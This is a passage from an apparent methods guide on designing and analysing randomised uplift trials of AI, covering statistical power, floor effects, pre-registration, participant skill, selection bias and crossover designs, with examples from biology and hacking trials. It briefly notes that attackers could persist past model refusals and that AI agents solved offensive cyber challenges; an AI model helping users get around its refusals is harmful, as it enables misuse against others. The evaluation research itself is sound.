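The trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds, but it provided evidence against the large effect the team had planned for. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in core-task success runs from 9.9 points lower with the AI to 6.9 points higher. The planned gain of 21.6 points and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians are both far outside that interval.

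Whether Active Site's trial was large enough depends on what size of effect would change a decision. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once they knew the trial's result. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%. A trial the size of Active Site's would have more than 90% power to detect a difference that large.

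A repeat of Active Site's trial may have to detect a much smaller effect. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, detecting a rise to 11% with 80% power would take about 510 people per arm. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so the real gap could be much larger, but a team that plans for a large effect takes the same risk Active Site took.

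### Floor and ceiling effects

A task can hide real differences between the arms if it is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without the AI (a floor effect), or so easy that nearly everyone succeeds (a ceiling effect). Suppose again that the AI doubles the odds of success and that each arm has about 76 people. If half the internet-only arm succeeds, the AI raises the rate to 67%, and the trial detects this about two thirds of the time. If 95% succeed, the AI raises the rate only to 97.4%, and the trial detects this about one time in five.

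Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, attributes the weak primary result to the low success rate. When only about 6% of participants succeed, one or two lucky ones can greatly change the comparison. Differences are easier to detect on individual tasks with success rates nearer 50%, but only the cell-growing task was near that level. Success rates on the DNA, virus and RNA tasks were all below 20%, so those comparisons were imprecise too.

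*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking for floor and ceiling effects in a pilot. The pilot needs participants like those in the trial, because staff and consultants who know the techniques tend to underestimate how hard beginners will find them. Hong and colleagues also suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give people time to finish.

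Biosecurity researchers worry about procedures that novices can't complete alone, so an easier task would solve the statistical problem but might defeat the purpose of the study. If half the internet-only arm could make a virus in eight weeks, lack of AI help would not be much of a barrier. A low success rate without AI is therefore part of what makes an outcome relevant. A team can keep the hard task and measure progress on it in finer detail.

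### Partial success, steps and time

Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got on each task and how long they took.

| Outcome | Gain in sensitivity | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing success on the core tasks | None: a person who fails at the last step counts the same as one who never started | Little, if the decision depends on whether novices can finish |
| Milestones (one partial goal per task) | More people reach them, if they come early enough | People who reach one may never finish |
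| Ordered steps | Every participant's progress counts, including that of people who fail | Early steps may be trivial, and all steps may count as equally important |
| Time to completion | Distinguishes people who finish quickly from people who finish late | Speed may not matter to someone with no deadline |

The team registered the milestones in advance, but they were not much more sensitive than success on the full tasks. For growing cells, 75.3% of the AI arm and 64.5% of the internet-only arm reached the milestone (p = 0.099). No other milestone showed a significant difference either, partly because most came late in a task. In the AI arm, fewer people reached the virus milestone (10) than met the criterion for success on the full task (14), because the two used different measurements with separate thresholds. A milestone can only help a trial avoid a floor effect if people reach it well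 before they finish the task, and a pilot can show whether they do.

The AI looked better when the team measured progress through ordered steps. The team divided the four tasks after liquid handling into 22 steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are far from independent, because someone who stops at step two of a task also misses every later step. A few extra people starting a task can therefore put an arm ahead at every step of it.

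A better analysis uses only the furthest step each person reached. Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression, which estimates how much the AI multiplies the odds of getting past any given step. For each of the four tasks, the estimated probability that the AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The regression assumes that the AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step, which is doubtful for assembling DNA, where the AI arm was ahead until the end and then fell behind.

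The steps also differ in importance. The earliest was the participant's own report of starting the task, and the next was often a request for materials. A chatbot may well encourage people to start without making them more able to finish. Step scores also depend on how researchers code them. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-coded one step of the DNA task, and the number of AI-arm participants counted as passing it fell from 56 to 33.

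The team measured time to completion as the average number of days before people succeeded, counting the whole period for those who never did. For growing cells, the average was 33.3 days with the AI and 39.3 without it, a difference of six days (95% interval 1 to 11). This measure combines speed with success rate, so the six days are not simply time saved by people who would have succeeded anyway. It was also uninformative for the core sequence, where almost nobody finished and the averages were 52.0 and 51.9 days out of 53.

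Results for a single task can also mislead when people must complete another task first. Participants could only try to produce the virus after they had grown cells successfully, and more people in the AI arm had done that. Some of the AI arm's lead on the virus task (18% against 12%) may therefore come from help with the cells. The comparison is still a fair estimate of how access to the AI affected the number of people who produced the virus in this trial, but not of how much the AI helped with the virus task itself.

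How much weight each outcome deserves depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether novices can already make a virus with a chatbot's help should look at completed sequences. Someone forecasting what next year's models will make possible may learn more from the steps, because they show where people get stuck. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps are more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible, but testing it would require giving participants more time. In the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, one researcher complained that people often confuse how well novices use AI now with how well they would use it after years of practice. An eight-week trial can measure only how well they use it now, whichever outcome the team chooses.

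### Pooling the five tasks

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model to try to get more from the data. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for the effect and updates it with the data. This gives a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. Their model allowed for differences in skill between participants and used partial pooling, which pulls each task's estimate towards the average across tasks, most strongly where the data are sparse.

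For a typical new task of the same kind, the statistical model gave a risk ratio of 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that the AI helps. For the core sequence, it gave 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though slightly fewer people in the AI arm had completed it. This second estimate is above 1 because the model also uses the other results, especially the more favourable ones.

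Pooling the tasks is reasonable if the AI helps to a similar degree on each, as the model partly assumes. But Hong and colleagues report that the chatbots gave useful instructions for growing cells and often got the DNA task wrong, so an average over the two may not describe either. The estimate for a typical task also generalises from only five tasks, and the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The analysis usefully summarises modest, uncertain evidence that the AI helped, but it shouldn't replace the primary result.

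### Registering the plan

A team with five tasks, two sets of participants, several measures of progress and more than one statistical test can usually find a significant result. Active Site could have announced that AI significantly improves novices' laboratory skills, citing the participants with full attendance who grew cells. But it had named its primary outcome in advance, so readers would have noticed the switch.

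Pre-registration means filing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan typically gives the hypothesis, the primary outcome, the sample size and the main test. Readers can then separate confirmatory results, which test a prediction the team had committed to, from exploratory ones, which the team found while analyzing the data. Exploratory results are often worth reporting, but they need to be confirmed with new data before anyone relies on them.

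A statistical analysis plan is more detailed and says how the team will handle dropouts, missing data and each calculation. Hong and colleagues registered theirs after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who was in which arm. They also wrote the analysis code before unblinding. A plan written this late gives weaker protection than one written before the first session, because staff could already see that few people were succeeding. But they couldn't see which arm was ahead, so they couldn't deliberately choose a method that favoured the AI.

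The choice of test shows why this flexibility can be useful. The team had pre-registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when there are very few successes. The team switched to Fisher's exact test before unblinding, which made the analysis more accurate than the original plan would have.

The team also changed some of the criteria for success:

- On the second day, it added an easier standard for handling liquids, because so few people were passing and everyone needed to pass before moving on.
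- Before anyone submitted DNA, it cut the required amount to a fifth, to match what the supplied kit could produce.
- After the trial but before unblinding, it cut the required amount of virus to a fifth, because participants had received too little starting material to reach the original target reliably.

All three changes applied equally to both arms, and the team gave a practical reason for each. The last change is the most troubling, because producing the virus is part of the primary outcome and the team already had the samples. It can't have been designed to favour one arm, but it changed what the trial measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises teams that change a metric to report the results under both versions. This would also help anyone repeating the trial tell whether a different success rate came from better models or from a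 different threshold.

Predictions are worth registering too. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says the forecasts were a very useful reference point. Without them, many readers would probably have said they had expected the result.

### Multiple comparisons and stricter thresholds

Even a registered plan can contain too many tests. Hong and colleagues specified four secondary outcomes, one for each task after liquid handling, and tested each at the 5% level. If the AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 here. The p-value for growing cells among full attenders was 0.025, which is above that threshold.

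The team chose not to correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task reflects a distinct skill. This is a fair argument for a reader who was interested in growing cells before seeing the results, but not for one who picks the most striking result from the list and concludes that AI improves laboratory work. As registered, the team also used one-sided tests, which halve the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. A two-sided test of the same result would give about 0.05.

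*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues for a 0.5% significance threshold because a young field can easily build on false positives. Suppose researchers test 100 claims, of which 10 are true, and each study has 80% power. At the usual 5% threshold, they will find about 8 true effects and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of their discoveries will be wrong. At 0.5%, they will find only about 0.45 false ones, or about one in 19 discoveries. The guidelines allow looser thresholds for direct replications and very large registered studies, and suggest describing results as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" evidence instead of sorting them into significant and non-significant.

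The main objection to the stricter threshold is that keeping 80% power takes about 70% more participants. Without them, power falls to about 50%, and researchers miss about half of the true effects. Under its original assumptions, Active Site's trial would have needed about 140 people per arm at this threshold instead of 75. Detecting a doubling of the odds from the observed success rate would have taken about 315 per arm with the trial's one-sided 5% test, and about 680 with a two-sided 0.5% test. The trial cost $1.9 million with 153 participants. Most of that was fixed cost, according to METR, but finding 1,360 novices who can spend eight weeks in a laboratory would be difficult on any budget.

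The case for requiring p below 0.005 also depends on most new claims being false. In uplift studies, the AI is often quite likely to help at least a little, and the harder question is how much. A false alarm and a missed effect may also do very different amounts of harm. If a chatbot does make it easier to produce a dangerous virus, a developer that waits for p below 0.005 before adding safeguards could add them too late.

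For decisions like that, a team can instead register the largest tolerable benefit from the AI, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. The guidelines recommend considering this approach, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect. If Active Site had registered a limit of 10 percentage points on the core tasks, its data would have ruled out a larger benefit, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 6.9. With a limit of 5 points, the same data would have been inconclusive.

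## Skill, experience with AI and who agrees to take part

Two teams can test the same model with the same registered outcome and analysis and still get different results because only one of them recruited people who use chatbots every day. Both samples may also be atypical, because everyone who joins an uplift study has agreed to be randomly assigned to work with or without the AI.

### Two kinds of skill

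Participants differ in their skill at the task and their skill at using AI. Skill at the task raises scores in both arms, while skill at using AI raises them only in the AI arm and so directly changes the size of the treatment effect. Skill at the task can also change the effect, for example if the AI supplies knowledge that only weak participants lack, or if only strong participants notice its mistakes.

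Here are some invented average scores for four kinds of student in the server study:

| Student | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak at security, new to chatbots | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Weak at security, practised with chatbots | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Strong at security, new to chatbots | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Strong at security, practised with chatbots | 60 | 75 | 15 |

If a team recruits only students who are weak at security, and a fifth of them are practised with chatbots, it will find an average gain of about 9 points. If a second team recruits equally weak students, but four fifths of them are practised with chatbots, it will find an average gain of about 21. Both results are correct for the students recruited. The comparison groups both average 25, so nobody could tell why the results differ unless the teams had asked about chatbot use.

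Good evidence suggests that working well with AI is a distinct skill from working well alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered alone first, and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and with AI fitted the data better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.64 in the group whose ability to work alone was measured most precisely.

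The AI helped weaker participants most, narrowing the gap between them and strong participants by roughly 59%. Strong participants still tended to score highest with the AI. People whose prompts showed a better grasp of what information the model could provide did better with it, but no better alone. The questions were short and the models were old, so the 59% figure is a poor guide to how much AI would narrow the gap over eight weeks of laboratory work.

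Skill with one model may not carry over to another. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 1,621 people who received written advice from an AI but couldn't converse with it. On some tasks, they differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. Someone who accepts almost all of an AI's advice will look skilled with an accurate model but unskilled with an unreliable one.

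A study of a hacking contest gives similar but less clear evidence. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university contest. Some people with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while people with intermediate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. But everyone in the study had the assistant, so the results can't show how much it helped either group. The team also measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI, which partly reflects their security skill.

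### Making the arms alike

Random assignment balances both skills on average, but the arms of a single trial can still differ by chance. Suppose 30 of the 150 students in the server study are strong at security and score 35 points more than the rest. Each arm should get about 15 of them, but about one time in 15 the split will be 20 to 10 or worse. A 20–10 split moves the estimated effect by 4.7 points, nearly half of the true 10-point gain.

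Stratified randomisation prevents this. Before assignment, the researchers sort participants into groups, called strata, and randomise separately within each one. If they put the 30 strong students in their own stratum, exactly 15 go to each arm. Researchers can stratify by AI experience as well, but each added variable leaves fewer people in each stratum. Three levels of security skill, three of AI experience and two sites make 18 strata, with about eight students in each. The analysis should also account for the strata, or it will overstate the uncertainty.

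In a matched-pairs design, researchers pair the most similar people and randomly give the AI to one member of each pair. This can balance several traits at once in a small study. However, researchers must recruit people before they can pair them, and if one member of a pair drops out, the usual paired analysis excludes the other as well.

Covariate adjustment works at the analysis stage. Everyone takes a baseline test before assignment, and a regression estimates how final scores rise with baseline scores. The researchers then compare the arms as if both had started with the same average. If the baseline score has a correlation of *r* with the final score, then:

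> variance after adjustment = (1 − *r*²) × variance before adjustment

The reason is easier to see when both scores are measured in standard deviations. The best straight-line prediction of a person's final score then rises by *r* for each standard deviation they are above average on the baseline test. The predictions therefore have a variance of *r*², out of the final scores' total variance of 1. The prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the errors have the remaining variance, 1 − *r*², and only they still make the comparison uncertain.

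In *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies*, scores on a skills test had a correlation of 0.344 with progress in a two-day hacking exercise, which is a realistic value of *r*. Since 0.344² is 0.12, adjusting for such a test would remove about 12% of the variance. In the server study, this would lower the standard error from 3.9 to 3.7 points, the same improvement as recruiting 20 more students. Halving the variance would require a correlation of about 0.71.

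Matching helps in the same way. If two people have identical baseline scores, the correlation between their final scores is *r*², and the variance of the difference between those final scores is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − *r*². Careful matching on a trait that barely predicts performance therefore reduces the variance very little.

It isn't always obvious which traits predict performance. Eight of the ten highest scorers in Tang and colleagues' contest had entered two or fewer contests before, so the number of past contests would have been a poor predictor. In the screening study, people with the OSCP, a practical hacking certificate, got further than people without it. Adding the skills test as a predictor alongside the certificate explained only another 5.2% of the variance. Asking about certificates takes seconds, so it may be a better use of participants' time than a long test.

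A baseline test taken without AI will probably predict results better in the internet-only arm than in the AI arm, where skill at using AI also matters. A team can measure that skill with, for instance, a short chatbot exercise before assigning people to arms. It shouldn't adjust for anything that happens after assignment, such as how many prompts people send, because access to AI may affect it. The registered plan should list the covariates the team will adjust for.

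Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested instead giving all participants introductory training to even out their AI skills. This reduces the variation, but the trial then estimates the effect of AI on trained people. If only the AI arm gets the training, the estimate also includes the effect of anything the training taught them about the task. Training both arms avoids that problem, but it means teaching half the participants to use a tool they can't use in the trial.

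A short lesson can't replace months of practice. Whether to train participants depends on what the study is meant to estimate. A government that wants to know what the public could do with a model tomorrow should probably leave participants untrained, while one worried about determined users should want participants who are well practised.

### Penetration testers in matched pairs

Matching can balance skill between the arms of a small study. In *Beyond Automation* (November 2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience in penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They sorted the participants into four levels using their CVs and past projects. They then paired people with similar backgrounds, taking experience with language models into account where they could, and randomly gave the AI to one member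 of each pair. Each arm ended up with three people at the highest level, ten at the second, six at the third and one at the lowest.

Each participant had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a practice company network. The AI arm used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself. Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it 1 to 8 points for severity.

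| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.0 | 26.8 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 |
| Mean number of confirmed findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Testers with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Highest individual score | 135 | 158 |

The person with the AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would happen about once in 2,500 studies. So 40 people were enough here, mainly because the effect was so large.

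Matching balanced the arms but left wide differences between individuals. Two testers who put about the same amount of text through the model scored 12 and 135. The highest scorer had no AI, although half of the no-AI arm scored 13 or less. A team that repeated the study with 40 other testers could easily find a much larger or smaller average gain, even if it also found that the AI helped.

Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application, so the gain might have been much smaller on a network without that weakness. When Yu and colleagues ran the AI by itself, it scored 76, more than the average tester who had its help, but it never reached the internal network. Much of the gain in points may therefore have needed little skill from the tester, while reaching the internal network seems to have needed a person's direction.

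The study also included a survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 95% of whom had used language models in this work during the past year. For people like them, working without AI is unusual. The trial may partly have measured how much worse testers do without a tool they rely on, which is not the same as how much they improved when they first got it.

### Novices and technical participants in the RAND trial

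A government worried about hacking may care more about who benefits from AI models than about the average benefit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to study this in people below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three attack chains, in which each step of a break-in leads to the next.

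On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, which is the same floor effect that weakened Active Site's trial. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. Novices gained most on the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue.

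The 13-point gap between the gains for novices (18 points) and technical participants (5 points) is too uncertain to show that AI helps novices more. If the trial had four equal groups of about 39 people (novices and technical participants, with and without AI), and about half of each group completed the chain, the estimated gain within each tier would have a standard error of about 11 points. The gap between the two gains combines the uncertainty of both, so its standard error would be about 16 points, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −18 to 44.

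With success rates near one half, a trial needs about 460 people in total for 80% power to detect an average gain of 13 points. To detect a 13-point difference in gain between two tiers of equal size, it needs about 1,860, which is the fourfold increase from the earlier discussion of sample size. Unequal tiers require even more people. If only a fifth of participants are experts, the increase is a little over sixfold, because there are too few experts to estimate their gain precisely. Differences between subgroups are also usually smaller than the average effect. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect, even with equal tiers.

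Finding a significant effect in one subgroup and not in another doesn't test whether the effects differ, though researchers often compare subgroups this way. The same is true of comparisons between separate studies. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied people working out what unfamiliar software does. With a language model, 24 novices about doubled their rate of understanding, while 24 experts gained a negligible amount. That fits the idea that AI helps novices more, but a sound test would compare the two gains directly and report an interval for the difference between them.

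Whether AI helps one skill tier more than another also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. If novices complete the chain 30% of the time without AI and technical participants 90% of the time, an AI that multiplies everyone's odds of success by 2.15 will raise the rates to about 48% and 95%. The gains would be 18 and 5 percentage points, as in the RAND trial, although the AI improves both tiers' odds equally. A team should decide in advance which measure it will use.

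A team can get more information from the same number of people by using their baseline scores directly instead of splitting them into "low" and "high" groups. If the gain from AI changes steadily with skill, splitting at the median loses about as much information as discarding a third of the sample. Recruiting people at both extremes of skill also helps, though the team then learns less about people in the middle.

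### When teams choose whether to use AI

Hacking competitions have many more participants than trials do. Hack The Box, a company that runs security exercises, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. Of the AI teams, 87 (73%) solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams, so the AI teams' success rate was about 1.6 times as high. The report's headline figure is 3.2, which is the average of the success-rate ratios for each challenge.

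The contest had nearly seven times as many teams as the RAND trial had people, but the teams chose whether to enter with AI. Teams that can set up and direct AI agents may be more skilled or more committed to begin with. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that bias.

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports on a later contest, the company's 2026 business competition, in which 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Agents may have helped teams rank higher, or the best teams may have adopted agents first. The company acknowledges that the association does not prove that the agents improved performance.

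In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges also fell from 3.2 times among all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%, but this doesn't establish that AI helps weak teams most. Hack The Box defined these tiers by final ranking, which already includes any help from the AI, so an average team whose agents lift it into the top 5% counts as elite. The largest possible ratio also shrinks as human teams approach a perfect score. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, the AI teams can't do more than 1.67 times as well. To compare tiers fairly, the company would have needed to measure skill before the contest.

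Sources disagree on whether the AI teams were faster or slower. Hack The Box's report puts the AI teams 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* puts them marginally slower. Either result would be hard to interpret, because only teams that solve a challenge have a solving time. If AI helps slow teams finish, their times are added to the AI average, which can make the AI teams look slower. RAND's estimates that AI made successful novices 2.2 times faster and successful technical participants 1.4 times faster have the same weakness, and they are not statistically significant.

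### Developers who would not work without AI

Randomisation stops people from choosing their arm, but they can still refuse to take part. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it followed up its early-2025 trial, in which AI had made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the earlier trial. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

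With AI, tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR still believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considers its experiment an unreliable guide to how much.

The main reason is that a growing share of developers refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common and makes the two experiments harder to compare.

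An experiment can miss a large effect if developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose AI saves 90% of the time on one task in ten and 4% on the rest, for an average saving of 12.6%. If developers withhold that one task in ten, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of only 4%, which is accurate for the submitted tasks but understates the saving across all their work.

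Some developers also dropped tasks after random assignment, more often when they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. This is a more serious problem than withholding tasks, because it biases the comparison even for the tasks they submitted. If they mainly gave up on the longest tasks, working without AI would look too fast, and the AI would again seem less useful than it was.

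METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. That is the most likely direction of the bias, but it depends on developers being right about where AI helps, and METR's earlier study found that developers' estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable. TFD (2026) reanalysed the new data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found some support for METR's view. It estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no measure of uncertainty.

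To allow for the missing data, TFD also assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the sample. This raised the estimated speedup from 6% to 20%. TFD describes this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards high speedups. It shows that plausible amounts of selection could triple the estimate, but nobody can correct for tasks that never entered the data.

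METR is considering several remedies, most of which have drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions would persuade more people to comply. Assigning everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the tasks would no longer come from their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but it would drive away even more of the people who refuse to work without AI and reduce statistical power.

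Future trials can at least record who declines and why. A team could ask everyone it approaches how much they use AI and how much they expect it to help them, then report how those who refuse differ from those who join. If heavy AI users refuse twice as often as others, readers can judge in which direction the result may be biased.

### Students in place of attackers and experts

In studies of misuse, the people researchers most want to study will never volunteer, so researchers use stand-ins, most often students or other novices and sometimes professionals. For a study of hackers' errors of judgement, IARPA (2025), the US intelligence community's research agency, recruited 34 experienced red teamers, who attack systems to test their defences. Red teamers' skills are closer to those of real hackers, but red teamers are scarce, so the screening study suggests accepting people with a certificate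 and using a skills test to find capable people without one.

Cost also leads researchers to use students in place of experts. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Such a study will overstate the benefit to lawyers if AI mostly supplies missing knowledge, and understate it if people need a lawyer's judgement to use the AI well. Including a small group of experts in the same trial would reveal a very large difference between their benefit and the students', but not a modest one.

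In the RAND trial, novices are a reasonable match in skill for low-skilled attackers, but they differ in motivation, time and willingness to break rules. The model refused a request from half of the participants in the AI arm, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. A paid volunteer may give up at that point, while an attacker can switch to another model or spend a month finding a way around the refusal. On the other hand, students may be better educated and more used to chatbots than many would-be attackers.

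A positive result is therefore easier to use than a negative one. If novices with AI complete an attack that similar people without it can't, some attackers probably can too. If the novices fail, attackers with more time or better tools may still succeed. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) have already reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that newer AI agents solved all of RAND's challenges with little guidance.

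The average effect can also hide how much AI helps the people who matter most. A single unusually capable and persistent attacker could do great harm with AI's help, even if AI barely helps anyone else. If one volunteer in a thousand is both that capable and that persistent, a trial with 77 people in its AI arm, like Active Site's, has about a 7% chance of including at least one such person in that arm. A team worried about such people would do better to seek them out and study them closely than to add more ordinary volunteers.

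## Learning during the study and carryover between conditions

People also change during a trial. A student who attacks five practice servers in one afternoon will probably be better at it by the fifth, and may have learned which prompts get useful answers. Two teams can therefore recruit similar students and still get different results because one gave them an afternoon and the other a month.

### Four kinds of learning

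Participants can learn four different things during an uplift study, and each affects the result in its own way.

| What people learn | Example | With separate arms | When everyone works in both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | How break-ins usually proceed | Raises scores in both arms | Raises scores in whichever condition comes second |
| The tool | Which prompts get useful answers | The AI's benefit grows during the study | The AI's benefit depends on how long people have had it |
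| The test format | What earns partial credit | Raises scores in both arms | Raises scores in whichever condition comes second |
| Knowledge taken from the AI | A technique the chatbot explained | Counts as part of the AI's benefit | Raises later scores without the AI, so the AI looks less useful |

The AI can also make people learn the task more slowly. Someone who pastes in the chatbot's commands without reading them gets less practice than someone who has to work them out. If different people work with and without the AI, this slower learning is part of the AI's effect. But it distorts the comparison if the same person has to work without the AI afterwards.

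### The two-period crossover

A crossover is a paired design in which the order of the conditions is randomised. Each person works under both conditions, so their general ability cancels out in the comparison. In the simplest version, half the students use the AI in the first period and work without it in the second, and the other half do the reverse.

Suppose the students in the server study average 40 points without the AI, the AI adds 10, and practice adds 6 in the second period. Statisticians call those 6 points a period effect.

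| Group | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 + 6 = 46 | 4 |
| AI second | 40 | 40 + 10 + 6 = 56 | 16 |

If every student had used the AI first, the team would have estimated a gain of 4 points, and if every student had used it second, 16 points. Averaging the two groups' results gives the correct gain of 10, because practice lowers the first estimate by 6 and raises the second by 6.

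Now suppose the AI-first students remember everything the chatbot taught them and keep its full 10-point benefit after they lose access. This is carryover, an effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later one.

| Group | First period | Second period | With AI minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 + 6 + 10 = 56 | −6 |
| AI second | 40 | 40 + 10 + 6 = 56 | 16 |

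The average is now 5 points. The AI is as useful as before, but the estimate has halved. In general, if *c*(AI) is what people carry from the AI into later work without it, and *c*(no AI) is what they carry in the other direction, then:

> estimated effect = true effect + (*c*(no AI) − *c*(AI))/2

Carryover can also make the AI look better than it is. If the AI-first students only copied commands and missed the 6 points from practice, *c*(AI) would be −6 and the estimate would be 13.

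The formula shows that carryover does no harm if it is equal in both directions. BEBAC's *Carryover a Never Ending Story*, a guide to trials that compare a test drug with a reference drug, assumes this and drops carryover from its equations. The assumption is much less plausible when one condition is a drug and the other a placebo. As *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains, a drug taken first can have a lingering effect that makes the placebo look effective, but a placebo taken first is unlikely to affect the drug's results. Comparing two chatbots is more like comparing two drugs, while comparing a chatbot with no chatbot is more like comparing a drug with a placebo.

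### Counterbalancing

Human-computer interaction researchers have long tested people on several devices in turn. They counterbalance the order, which means varying it across participants to balance out the effects of practice. With three or more conditions, they often use a Latin square, a grid in which each row gives the order for one group of participants and each condition appears once in every row and column.

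MacKenzie, in *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs*, points out that an ordinary Latin square still leaves an imbalance. With the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, two of the three groups do B immediately after A, so B benefits more often from practice on A. A balanced Latin square fixes this. Here is one for four conditions, which might be internet only, an older chatbot, a newer chatbot and a coding agent:

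| Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, every condition comes immediately after every other condition exactly once. No such square exists for three or five conditions, but a team with three can use all six possible orders.

Counterbalancing only balances learning that carries over equally in both directions. Unequal carryover is called asymmetric skill transfer. Gray and Veksler observed this when participants trained on one of two versions of an interface for programming shows, then switched to the other. One group immediately dropped its old routines and adopted new ones, while the other kept its original habits. MacKenzie advises using a separate group for each condition if there is any sign that this might happen.

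Trials of people working with AI have also relied on counterbalancing. In *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, participants assigned diagnosis codes to ten long medical notes and then ten short ones. Half used an AI tool for the long notes and worked manually on the short ones, and half did the opposite. This cancels the effect of note length, which is a large period effect. It wouldn't cancel the benefit to someone who learned a code from the tool and remembered it while working manually.

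### Why washout fails for knowledge

Medical researchers also limit carryover with a washout period, a gap between treatments that lets the first one wear off. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that researchers set its length on scientific grounds, such as a drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it. After five half-lives, only about 3% of the drug remains.

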